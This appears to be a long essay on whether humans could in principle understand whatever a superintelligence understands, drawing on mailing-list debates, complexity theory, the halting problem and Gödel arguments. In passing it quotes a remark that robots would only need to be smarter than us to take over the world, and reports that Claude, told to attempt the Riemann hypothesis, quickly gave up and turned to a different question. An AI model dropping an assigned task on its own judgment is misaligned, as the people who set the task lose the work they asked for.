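Corbin (2002), in *Universality of Human Intelligence*, called an entity "universally intelligent" if it could understand anything, given enough time. He thought most people reach this threshold at around 14 or 16, when they learn to condense their earlier thinking into sentences and build on those, a process called "chunking" in the thread. Corbin compared his conjecture to the Church–Turing thesis, but he had no definition of understanding as exact as Church's and Turing's definitions of calculability.

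Leitl objected that a dog running for a billion years would not invent quantum physics, and that human hardware had barely changed in 50,000 years. Yudkowsky returned to the Chinese room, replacing the man with a simple processor. He thought humans obviously had limits too, on the kinds of pattern their neurons can learn and how many things they can hold in short-term memory. He also sketched a proof about any pattern whose shortest description as a Turing machine is larger than the brain, which generalized his quintillion-state argument of 1998.

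Sandberg defined understanding something as representing it in a way that lets one predict it, and how it would interact with other things, at some suitable level of detail. A rabbit understands carrots well enough to dig them up and eat them. A person may also know how to grow and cook them, and a biologist may know about their chemistry and genetics.

Sandberg accepted Yudkowsky's proof, but his own definition makes it less damaging to Corbin. Nobody can track every molecule in a sealed jar of air, yet people understand the air well enough to predict that heating it will raise its pressure. Something too large for a human mind to hold may still have a useful description that a human can hold. To refute Corbin, Yudkowsky needed a case in which a superintelligence has a useful description that no human could hold in mind.

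Corbin (2002) set aside anything that no finite intelligence could understand, and claimed that no alien or superintelligence is smarter than humans "except for time and speed". He gave the example of a mathematician who has checked an extremely complicated proof. The mathematician has not memorised the proof and may be unable to answer questions about it now. But he could have answered each question at some point while studying it, and his notes show that he checked every step. After a trillion-year calculation, he would be like a librarian who knew where to find any intermediate result, though he might have to search for two million years to answer a question about one part of it.

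Sandberg thought this was too weak, and more like knowing where something is written than knowing what is written. Someone who understands an idea can usually draw inferences from it and use it. He added that some kinds of understanding require acting within a time limit, such as understanding football well enough to play it or wit well enough to make a quick retort at a party.

Sandberg also suggested that two minds might each understand everything understandable, but through different basic concepts, with no translation that either could follow. Corbin (2002) doubted this because he thought understanding reveals a real structure, as when Kepler found ellipses in the planetary data, so any rival account would match it and the match would be easy to see. The definitions by Church and Turing are a good example. But Church and Turing were both human, and Corbin gave no reason to expect that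 an alien's concepts would be as easy to match with ours.

Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the trillion-year human seemed to know nothing and to be acting as "an unnecessarily complex CPU". He argued that if an idea is represented only on paper and has no interesting effect on the person's own thinking, the real understanding is on the paper.

Corbin agreed that simulating is different from understanding, but said that his mathematician had done more than act like a Turing machine. To explain, he wrote an imaginary interview in which a superintelligence proved in 2061 that X implies Y, and after a trillion years the mathematician knows it too. The mathematician can say that X holds under conditions A, B, C, D, E and quite a few others that he would have to look up, and he can explain each of them in great depth. He tells the interviewer that if he can't understand something the superintelligences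 know, they don't really understand it either.

Corbin's example was the chess ending of king, rook and bishop against king and two knights. Computer analysis had solved it, showing that the win can take more than 200 moves. (Corbin first gave the number as 332 and later seems to have used 233.) For most of those moves, even a grandmaster sees no progress. A superintelligence might play the ending perfectly, but Corbin thought it would have no more insight than humans, because the ending offered no insight to find.

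### Ideas too large to hold at once

Yudkowsky answered that Corbin had chosen a convenient example, because both X and Y happened to break down into a manageable number of human-sized concepts, which broke down into more human-sized concepts, and so on. He asked Corbin to imagine a regularity much simpler than the system it described, but still too large for a human brain to hold at once. A superintelligence could easily treat such regularities as single concepts, combining and adjusting them, while humans could not conceive of them.

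He then adapted the chess example. Suppose the solution to the ending contains no pattern, but is itself one of a million similar patterns that a superintelligence finds useful in some larger problem. It picked these from 300! possible patterns, a number with 615 digits. Yudkowsky claimed that a person simulating the superintelligence by hand would never discover even one of the million. Even with infinite time, the person could not grasp how the superintelligence saw them by examining its internal states. He summed up the problem as "Stack overflow", the error that occurs when a program runs out of room for tasks it has started but not finished.

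Yudkowsky concluded that humans can break into human-sized pieces only a tiny subset of the systems whose patterns some mind could learn. Robert Bradbury had to read his dense wording three times, and asked whether more than a dozen people on the planet could understand it. Yudkowsky replied, "There are a few more than there were before I made the statement." Charles Hixson was stuck on the word "holonic", which describes a whole whose parts are also wholes, and called the statement "unchunkable". He could have looked the word up, so this was the kind of difficulty Corbin expected people to overcome. Emlyn O'Regan, who had done a lot of work maintaining programs, found Yudkowsky's point easier to believe. He expected neural networks to solve some problems in ways that unenhanced humans would never understand in detail.

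The "tiny subset" is weaker evidence than it seems. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books in a library are readable, because people choose which strings to print. The patterns that matter in the real world may also be an unusual selection. Sandberg had noted that mathematics describes much of physics and seems to suit human brains, although it works less well for complex systems. But a superintelligence would have no obvious reason to use only patterns that fit in a human head. Yudkowsky had described a possible kind of idea that would refute Corbin, but he had no example, and it is hard to see how he could have given one that the other members would recognise.

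On 8 October, Corbin reported that the "current progress" was that the participants might not agree on what "understand" means. He thought chunking was often just making a list, sometimes with another list of relationships between the items. If the superintelligence keeps its lists in fast memory and the human keeps them in a filing cabinet, he saw no reason to say that only the superintelligence understands. It might feel more in control, but someone could give the human that feeling too.

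In the same message, Corbin refused to say that he understood a theorem when all he had was an extremely good book explaining it. The filing cabinet is much like that book, except that the mathematician has worked through everything in it. But Corbin was unsure whether a person who mastered a proof years ago still understands it.

His list of relationships also works better for some systems than for others. A chess solution with 233 parts has 27,028 pairs of parts, and a patient person could write a note about each pair. If the important facts are about how whole groups of parts behave together, there are about 10<sup>70</sup> possible groups, too many for even the superintelligence to list, so it would need a rule that summarised them. That leaves the original question of whether a human could understand the rule.

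Corbin also said that he had always meant understanding a theorem, not coming up with the proof, and that he was much less certain about creativity. Sullivan had made the same distinction in 1996. This distinction makes the universality claim easier to defend, but the claim then gives little support to the hope that humans could keep up with a superintelligence's discoveries by making them independently.

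### Hall's case for universal learners

The question reached an academic journal with *Self-improving AI*, in which the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this "universality" by analogy with Turing's universal machine. It is not quite what Corbin meant, and it also differs from human-level ability, since a mind that could build its equal might still be unable to build anything better.

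Hall gave three arguments against universality. The first was that animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI, and human learning may have a limit too. The second was that AI researchers had tried for half a century to write programs that kept learning, but every program had stalled, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest. The third was that every learner needs some built-in bias about which patterns to expect. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, so any learner efficient enough to be useful must be limited.

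Several of Hall's arguments on the other side were analogies. He argued that evolution also searches for new structures, and by the reasoning that applied to AM it should have stalled at single-celled life. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology barely changed for 100,000 years, so he thought modern humans must have crossed some mental threshold. He also cited Ray Solomonoff's mathematical method of prediction, which can provably find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can run it exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations. His most useful example for Corbin's side was that people can't visualise four-dimensional objects but can learn to represent them and predict their properties, and find this easier with practice.

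Hall was most impressed by the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memories, get stuck in their ways and die, but he saw no upper bound on what science as a whole could learn. If people could build one machine with human-level intelligence, they could build a community of such machines. He concluded that universality is possible, and that humans could in theory understand anything that any other universal learner can.

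This conclusion goes further than his evidence. Science is only a few centuries old, so not having seen a ceiling yet is a weak reason to think that there isn't one. Corbin was talking about most people over 16, but Hall allowed that the average person might be just below universality and suggested that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. A community can also know things that no member knows, as the Chinese room can understand a language that the man inside does not. And a learner could keep improving forever without being able to understand everything, just as someone can count up in even numbers forever without reaching an odd one.

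### Bostrom's later views

By 2005 Bostrom was emphasising that humans may be unable to understand what it would be like to be a posthuman, meaning a radically enhanced human, much as chimpanzees can't understand what it is like to be us. He argued that people would lack the brainpower, just as they can't visualise a 200-dimensional sphere or read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall. His argument did not require posthumans to do anything a Turing machine could not, or to have concepts that no finite sentence could express.

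Corbin could have accepted both examples. He allowed his hypothetical human unlimited time and paper, which would be enough for the library. Nobody can picture the sphere, but mathematicians can calculate its volume and prove theorems about it. The examples still show that people may lack an intuitive grasp of something they can handle by reasoning. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 1996 about the blind person and the Escher picture.

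In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building a better mind. A superintelligence might be very fast, consist of many smaller minds working together, or think in a qualitatively better way than humans. Each kind could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so he considered their indirect reach equal. Present-day humans have the same indirect reach if they can eventually create any kind of superintelligence.

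Rafal Smigrodzki had suggested something similar in the 2002 thread. He agreed with Yudkowsky about present human limits, but thought people could rebuild themselves until they could understand anything understandable. He expected the objection that this would no longer be human understanding, and answered that the successors would be continuing a human desire to understand. His claim differs from Corbin's, which was about an ordinary person with a pencil. Indirect reach supports an even weaker conclusion if people build a separate superintelligence, because Finney's point about the dogs applies and the builders need not understand what they have built.

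Bostrom was closer to Yudkowsky on direct reach. He thought there were probably problems that a superintelligence could solve but no number of unenhanced humans could. Such problems would tend to have many interdependent parts and, unlike the proof that Corbin's mathematician worked through, no steps that anyone could check separately. He noted that human working memory holds only about four or five chunks of information, and that a digital mind with more room might intuitively grasp relationships that people can handle only by laborious calculation. He speculated that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the job. But he described the ideas in question as too deep or complicated for humans "to discover or use effectively". A human who could do neither might still be able to follow a good explanation.

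## Time, memory and computational complexity

Sullivan and Corbin both gave their imaginary human unlimited time and paper. Computability theory likewise puts no limit on the number of steps. Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory problems need, and especially of how fast that need grows as the problems get bigger. A person and a superintelligence could be able to solve the same problems given unlimited time and memory, but differ vastly in what they can solve with limited amounts.

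### The cost of emulation

Suppose a superintelligence runs on a computer that carries out 10<sup>15</sup> steps per second. A clerk working through the same program by hand, at one step per second and without sleeping or making mistakes, would need 10<sup>15</sup> seconds, or about 32 million years, to reproduce one second of its thinking. Reproducing seven and a quarter minutes would take roughly as long as the universe has existed.

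Even this estimate is optimistic, because the clerk also has to find the right sheet of paper. If the computer's memory holds a trillion characters and a sheet holds 3,000, the clerk needs a stack of paper about 33 kilometres high. Recruiting all eight billion people would cut the 32 million years to a day and a half, but only if the work divided perfectly. It usually wouldn't, because many steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Each person would also follow only a tiny part of the thinking.

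Sullivan could accept all of this, since he had already compared the human to an old 8086 chip that can never catch up with a newer one. The clerk is always slower than the computer by the same factor, so doubling the computer's work doubles the clerk's. Nielsen suggested that this factor might instead grow with the size of the problem.

### Nielsen's quantum computer

On 22 July 1998, Nielsen sent the Extropians what he called a simple objection to Sullivan's essay. He argued that different types of computer may need very different physical resources for the same job, and gave the quantum computer as his example.

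An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of both. The usual way to describe qubits uses one number for every possible string of 0s and 1s. Ten qubits need 1,024 numbers, and each extra qubit doubles the total, so 300 qubits need about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen therefore thought that a quantum computer could simulate a few hundred qubits, while a classical computer, which doesn't use quantum effects to calculate, would need more resources than the observed universe contains.

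Nielsen said similar comments applied to factoring and certain search problems. The known advantage for searching is smaller. A quantum computer needs about a thousand steps to search a million unsorted items, since the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of items. He concluded that classical devices "such as the brain" may be qualitatively weaker than the laws of physics allow. A modest quantum computer might then be "incomprehensible" in the sense that no classical computer in our universe could simulate it.

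Nielsen called the argument "plausible though not watertight", and that is still a fair description. A classical computer can add up the contributions of all those numbers one at a time instead of storing them all. This needs little memory but takes exponentially long, though somebody might find a method that is also fast. Proving that no such method exists would also prove that some problems need little memory but a great deal of time. Whether such problems exist is an old and very hard question.

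In 2019 Google announced that a 53-qubit chip had done a sampling task in 200 seconds, and estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years. IBM replied that two and a half days would be enough, and a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences later did the task in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors. These results show how badly people can overestimate the difficulty of a task when they know only the existing methods for it, though they don't refute Nielsen, who had a few hundred qubits in mind.

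Even if Nielsen's assumption is right, it weakens the universality claim only to a limited extent. Sullivan was talking about a superintelligence on an ordinary digital computer. A Turing machine can also do everything a quantum computer does, given unlimited time and paper, so the objection applies only if the emulation must fit inside the real universe.

Nielsen also assumed that people can't understand what they can't simulate. But he was about to publish a textbook explaining how quantum computers work, and anyone can multiply the factors a quantum computer finds to check its answer. Following every step of a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it.

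### Aaronson's ceiling

Ten years later a complexity theorist independently made an argument very like Sullivan's. Scott Aaronson, who was then at MIT and worked mainly on quantum computing, had been reading *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, accepted that superintelligent AI was compatible with the laws of physics but gave five reasons for not devoting his life to the subject:

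- There were much easier questions that nobody could answer yet, and researchers would probably have to answer them first.
- The further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong goal.
- A few capable people were already working on the problem, so others were needed less.
- The Doomsday argument, which infers from our own position in history that humanity may not have a long future, made him less optimistic.
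- His own experience of AI research suggested that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

The last of these now looks far too pessimistic, since an AI has since overturned two standard assumptions in Aaronson's own field.

Aaronson had "real trouble" with only one idea, that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He based his objection on a comparison between Turing machines and finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no scratch paper. The clerk's three-state table for sorting beads is a finite automaton. It can test whether a number is divisible by three, but no finite automaton can test whether a string of any length has equal numbers of black and white beads, because it would have to keep a count that could exceed its number of states. A Turing machine can do this easily. Aaronson said it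 would be a mistake to expect other machines to be as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower.

Sullivan had used BlooP and FlooP to make the same point. Aaronson concluded that people who thought ten thousand times faster than us would be impressive, but that we could still understand their history "by playing it in extreme slow motion". However, one year of that history would take us 10,000 years to watch, so in practice we could not understand it.

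In the comments, Anna Salamon asked whether there was any natural sense in which humans, but not mice, are Turing-complete. She thought that mice with a device to record their results could probably emulate a Turing machine too, by learning Rule 110. This rule sets the colour of each cell in a row from its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which is enough for universal computation. Like Yudkowsky's token-pushing dog, such mice would show that this ability doesn't distinguish human minds. Salamon suspected that the argument was only an analogy, in which both intelligence and computation might have a plateau because they seem similar.

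Aaronson admitted that the analogy was "not all that strong". But he wasn't sure that anyone could train rats to do universal computation in a non-trivial sense, or even to compute XOR reliably, which means responding when exactly one of two signals is present. He thought the ability to "feed in an arbitrary program" is what separates humans from other animals. He joked that anyone who wanted to teach an animal something as absurd as sitting at a computer screen all its life should probably choose a human.

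This is a better criterion than just being able to act as a Turing machine. Bostrom's poodles need months of training to learn a small set of operations, while a person can read new instructions and start following them the same afternoon. This difference gives some support to the idea that humans have crossed a threshold that dogs haven't. But the criterion is still about following instructions, so Aaronson needed the same further step as Sullivan to get from that to understanding.

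### Complexity as a limit on superintelligence

Other writers have used complexity to argue that superintelligence would achieve less than people expect. They reason that if the important problems are inherently hard, they are hard for every mind, and a more intelligent one will get only a little further. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen collected examples of this argument and replied to them in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

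The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, for example, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only 70% as intelligent as itself, because the square root of two is about 1.4, which is 70% of two. Gwern objected that the AI could do better just by copying itself. The calculation is also odd because the less intelligent team had already built a mind twice as intelligent as itself.

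Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, also argued that some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers, so people who can push back that limit will never run out of work. This doesn't follow, because a problem that is hard for computers may be just as hard for people. Gwern pointed out that chess and Go are hard in the relevant sense, yet computers already play both better than any human.

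The idea of a wall has some merit, though, because how much extra speed helps depends on the problem. The truth-table test needs twice as many rows for each extra letter in the formula. A clerk who finishes one row per second can test a formula with 20 letters in about 12 days. A machine that is 10<sup>15</sup> times faster can manage about 70 letters in the same time, only 50 more. For a problem whose steps grow with the square of its size, the same machine could handle inputs about 32 million times larger than the clerk's.

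Gwern's main reply was that real tasks seldom require an exact solution to every case of a hard problem. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Even 20 cities allow about 60 million billion routes, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. But NP-hardness is about finding the shortest route for every possible list. Researchers have found the shortest route for one list of 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for a delivery company. An agent can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to recognise their surroundings.

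Gwern also argued that a small advantage can have large effects. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo's was 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time. Neither player can search all of chess, but Komodo can beat Carlsen without doing so. Gwern quoted Aaronson making the same point about robots, which would not have to solve every NP problem quickly to take over the world but would "merely need to be smarter than us".

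Gwern also criticised the universality claim, arguing that an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but that no such ant will ever exist, and its understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Corbin's mathematician.

Hacker News commenters found weak points in *Complexity No Bar to AI*. One distrusted claims that an NP-hard problem is easy "on average" unless the speaker says which cases the average includes. This is a reasonable complaint, because the cases that matter may be the hard ones. Another thought that physical experiments would limit an AI more than computation would. Building a particle accelerator takes years, however fast the AI thinks. Simulation can replace some experiments, but the commenter doubted that it could replace enough. This seems a more serious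 limit than NP-hardness, because approximate answers don't help when the necessary data don't exist yet.

The disagreement continues. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" Is Not a Technical Term. Hardness Is*, argues that complexity theory is a firmer basis for judging what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence, a word with no technical definition. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory offers no practical insight into the limits of AI or humans, because its results mostly concern exact methods that must work in every case. Adams has a point about definitions, but a precise theorem helps little if it is about the wrong task. The travelling salesman result, for example, is precise but would mislead anyone who used it to predict what a delivery company can do.

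### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Mathematicians have proved that some problems take a very long time to solve. For chess generalised to boards of any size, the time needed to work out who should win grows exponentially with the size of the board. Readers of Aaronson's blog discussed this in August 2009, after he and Yudkowsky had recorded a conversation about the Singularity. In the comments on Aaronson's (2009) *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, John Sidles remarked that computers were beating everyone at ordinary chess despite the theorem, and he called this a trend in which "provably hard is practically easy".

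A commenter called Stas described a chess position in which a queen could not beat two well-placed knights. Chess programs had got it wrong two years earlier. Sidles looked it up in an online database of solved endings and confirmed the draw in less than a second. Stas replied that adding a few pawns would take the position out of the database. Both were right. The theorem guarantees that chess eventually becomes too hard for any program as the board grows, but it sets no particular limit on how well a program can play on 64 squares.

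Many of the best-known limits on computation are only conjectures. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, but they believe this largely because people have long tried and failed to find quick methods. Two similar conjectures about much easier problems were disproved in October 2026.

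The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 9, the numbers −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for *n* numbers, and decades of work had made it only slightly faster. The second concerns all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Researchers had conjectured that no method could lower either exponent. They used these conjectures to argue that many other problems were hard, by showing that a faster method for any of those problems would also give a faster method for 3SUM or shortest paths.

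*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both conjectures with an algorithm that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had discovered. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The algorithm starts from an old recursive method for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers. That method computes every entry of the result, but the translated problems need only a small fraction of the entries, so the new algorithm skips every branch of the calculation that leads only to unwanted ones. The two researchers had previously tried similar approaches with different formulas and failed.

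Ignoring constant factors, the ratio between the old and new step counts for 3SUM with a billion numbers is a billion to the power 0.0008, or about 1.017, so the new method saves about 1.6% of the steps. To save half the steps, the list would need about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constant factors as enormous, so the new method is presumably slower for any list that fits in a real computer. They expect that others can improve the exponents.

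Researchers had proved that 3SUM needs about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, but only for methods that learn about the numbers by testing sums of up to three of them at a time. The new algorithm instead turns the numbers into an unweighted network and counts the triangles in it by multiplying matrices. Anyone who cites a proved limit on what a superintelligence could do should check which methods the proof covers, since a new method may fall outside it.

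Other conjectures have not been refuted. The new technique doesn't speed up the general search for values that make a logical formula true, for which the best known methods still take exponential time. It also doesn't give a faster way to decide whether any three of *n* points lie on a line. Researchers had considered that problem hard because 3SUM was supposed to be hard, and that reason no longer holds.

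The result gives some support to both sides of the argument about ceilings. An AI found an improvement that specialists had thought impossible, so a conjecture is weak evidence that no mind could do better. But the improvement lowers the exponent by less than a thousandth, so 3SUM is so far still almost as hard as everyone thought.

Complexity theory also suggests that a slower mind may be able to check a faster mind's answers. If a powerful helper supplies a suitable proof, a randomized checker can verify an answer to 3SUM on *n* numbers in about *n* steps, even when the answer is that no three of them sum to zero. For a billion numbers, at a billion steps per second, checking would take about one second and searching roughly 32 years, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

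But someone can check an answer without understanding it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes a proof by OpenAI's AI that begins where one of his papers left off. He thought he might need only an afternoon to check the calculations, but he would still not know why anyone would think to try that approach. Alman and Vassilevska Williams got further in understanding Claude's algorithm. They simplified and extended it and wrote up the central part for non-experts.

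## The halting problem and the limits of any machine

The halting problem is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Unlike chess, 3SUM and the travelling salesman problem, it can't be solved by any single method, even with unlimited time. Some people concluded from this that superintelligence was impossible, and others thought a related theorem put human minds above any machine. On the SL4 list, John Clark argued that an AI with a fixed goal would end up in an endless loop.

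### Turing's proof

Suppose a program H solves the halting problem. A programmer can then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops at once if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. This makes H wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

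Turing's 1936 paper does not frame the problem in terms of halting. Petzold (2007) pointed out in *Turing and the Halting Problem* that Turing's machines compute the endless digits of real numbers, so a satisfactory machine never stops, and one that gets stuck and prints no more digits has failed.

The proof does not rule out programs that give the right answer in a great many cases. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made this point in 2006 on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. The child's method for multiplying 13 by 12 is an easy case. Halving a whole number and ignoring the remainder always makes it smaller, so the left-hand number must reach 1, whatever it was at the start. We therefore know that the method halts for infinitely many inputs without having to run it on any of them.

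In late 1998 Clark retold Turing's proof to the Extropians as a dialogue, and correctly concluded that no general algorithm can solve the halting problem. But he took this to mean that a program "can never know if it will find a solution to a problem", when the proof shows only that no program can determine this in every case.

### The Goldbach machine

Clark's usual example was Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (10, for example, is 3 + 7). A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first number that fails. Clark (2000), in *Re: Immortality*, pointed out that anyone who could predict whether this program stops would have settled a question that brilliant people had failed to answer for centuries. He added that if the conjecture was "Turing undecidable", nobody would ever know whether it was true, or even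 that it was undecidable.

Strictly, a single conjecture can't be undecidable in Turing's sense, because either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Clark needed a different concept, that of a statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. His last remark then makes sense. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, simple arithmetic on a counterexample would refute it, so a proof that the axioms can't settle the conjecture would also show that it is true. "Never" is still too strong, because stronger axioms may prove what weaker ones can't.

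Fabulich (2000), in a reply under the same subject line, objected that real computers have finite memory. A Pentium II with 512 megabytes cannot hold a number with more than about 1.3 billion digits, so a computer with 1,024 megabytes could check whether the Pentium would ever halt. Checking that computer would take a still bigger one, and so on. This is true of the Pentium but doesn't help settle Goldbach's conjecture, because a computer that stops when its memory is full has not found a counterexample. Clark meant a machine that gets more tape whenever it needs it. Clark (1998), in *Searle*, had already explained that the tape doesn't have to be infinite, only of indeterminate length.

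### Powell's reply to Clark

The same disagreement came up on SL4 in October 2009, this time about goals. Ten years earlier, in *Objective morality*, Clark (1999) had imagined a moralist who builds an AI and makes it investigate, before anything else, whether objective morality exists. If it does exist but there is no proof, the moralist "will send the machine into a infinite loop". Clark advised against hardwiring an AI to work on any problem until it finds an answer. By 2009 he was applying the argument to fixed goals in general, which threatened Yudkowsky's hope of a Friendly AI, one whose goals would remain good for humans as it grew more capable.

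Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, answered with a theorem from a computer science paper. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, N, and it is deterministic, so each state always leads to the same next state. Within N steps, it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same loop forever.

A simple program repeatedly doubles a number, keeps only the last digit, and stops if it gets 0. Starting from 5, it gets 0 and stops. Starting from 1, it gets 2, 4, 8, 6 and then 2 again, so it will never stop. There are only ten digits, so ten steps are always enough to find out whether it will stop.

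Clark had argued, in a line Powell quoted, that if unlimited memory doesn't free a computer from such limits, a real computer must have them too. This reasoning is backwards, because the unlimited memory belongs to the program being predicted and lets it run forever without repeating itself. Limiting that memory makes the program easier to predict.

The paper warned that N would usually be too large for the method to be practical. Powell disagreed. He thought an AI could split its own code into small functions, each using a few megabytes of memory, and check them one by one. He expected "terabytes or less" of possible states, and people could already buy disks that big. But he had mistakenly calculated the number of memory states as the square of the number of bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so *n* bits have 2<sup>*n*</sup> states.

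| Memory | Powell's count of its states | Actual number of states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 bits | 90,000 | about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> |
| 64 kilobytes | about 275 billion | a number with about 158,000 digits |
| 1 megabyte | about 70 trillion | a number with about 2.5 million digits |

Terribile (1989), in *The Halting Problem*, had already applied the right formula to a 64-kilobyte memory in an online discussion twenty years earlier. Even 300 bits, less than 38 bytes, have far too many states to store on any disk, so Powell's claim that the method is tractable is wrong.

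A checker can detect a loop without storing every state. It can run two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other, and check whether they are ever in the same state at the same time, which must eventually happen if the program loops. Two copies need only about twice the memory, much like Fabulich's 1,024 megabytes, but the wait can still be extremely long. McCarthy described a finite version of Turing's theorem that rules out a general shortcut. It shows that no program can always determine, in far fewer than *n* steps, whether another program will stop within *n* steps.

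Splitting the code up doesn't guarantee success either, because two functions that each finish promptly on their own can still call each other forever. Programmers do prove that particular programs stop, usually by finding a quantity that keeps shrinking, like the number in the child's multiplication. They can also write in a restricted language such as BlooP, in which every program stops.

### Giving up without changing goals

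Powell's other argument, which does not depend on the number of states, was that a mind that repeats the same useless step forever "isn't a 'fixed goal mind', it's a moron". He wrote that boredom and a separate process that watches for a lack of progress are both just ways of noticing that something isn't working and trying something else.

He was right about this. Clark's moralist caused an endless loop by ordering the machine to continue until it had an answer. An order to find the largest prime number would do the same, even though that question is decidable, since Euclid proved that no largest prime exists. Other fixed goals give a machine a reason to stop. A machine whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible should abandon a hopeless proof attempt.

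A machine does not even have to decide which problems are hopeless. It can spend one minute on the first problem on its list, then two minutes on each of the first two, then three on each of the first three, and so on. It will never get stuck on one problem, and it will eventually solve every problem that its methods can solve.

The theoretical agent AIXI is a more formal counterexample to Clark's claim. Its one permanent goal is to maximise its reward, and it considers every program that could be producing what it observes. According to *I dream of AIXI*, a LessWrong post, the halting problem makes AIXI uncomputable, but a version with a time limit is computable. That version would be impractically slow, but it would always reach a decision without changing its goal.

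Clark did not change his mind. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Clark (2024) wrote that no intelligence could stay sane with a completely unalterable top goal, and suggested that boredom evolved for this reason. Boredom may well be useful, but a person who gets bored with one way of earning a living and tries another still has the same goal.

Part of his worry remains, because no rule about when to give up can be right every time. If a formula gave, for every program, a number of steps after which it was safe to give up, anyone could solve the halting problem by running the program for that long. People can sometimes find such a number for all machines of a given small size, but no formula can give it for every size. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols, starting on a blank tape, will never stop if it is still running after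 47,176,870 steps. Machines of that size have nearly 17 trillion possible rule tables.

Claude has shown that an AI can give up too early. According to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, a team at Anthropic told it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but it quickly gave up and turned to a similar question. In November 2026, it found a proof of the hypothesis with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, which Euronews reported in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

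### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers hoped that humans could escape these limits. They relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which, as the University of Pittsburgh's *Paradox* explains, shows that any consistent set of axioms for ordinary arithmetic leaves out some of its truths. The halting problem gives a quick way to see why. If a set of true axioms settled every question about whether a program stops, a clerk could list all the proofs, one after another, until the answer turned up. That would solve the halting problem. (The axioms must be ones that a mechanical procedure can list.)

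The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds are superior to machines, and Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose a machine can prove exactly the same arithmetical statements as some mathematician. Gödel's method turns the machine's design into a statement that amounts to "this machine will never prove this statement". If the machine is consistent, the statement is true and the machine cannot prove it. According to the argument, the mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician is not that machine. The same reasoning applies to every other machine.

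The mathematician sees only that the statement is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that much too. To go further, the mathematician would have to know that a set of rules as complicated as a human brain never leads to a contradiction. Experts have been wrong about far simpler rules. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. There are also true statements that a particular person cannot consistently assert. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with roughly the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence," which everyone else can see is true.

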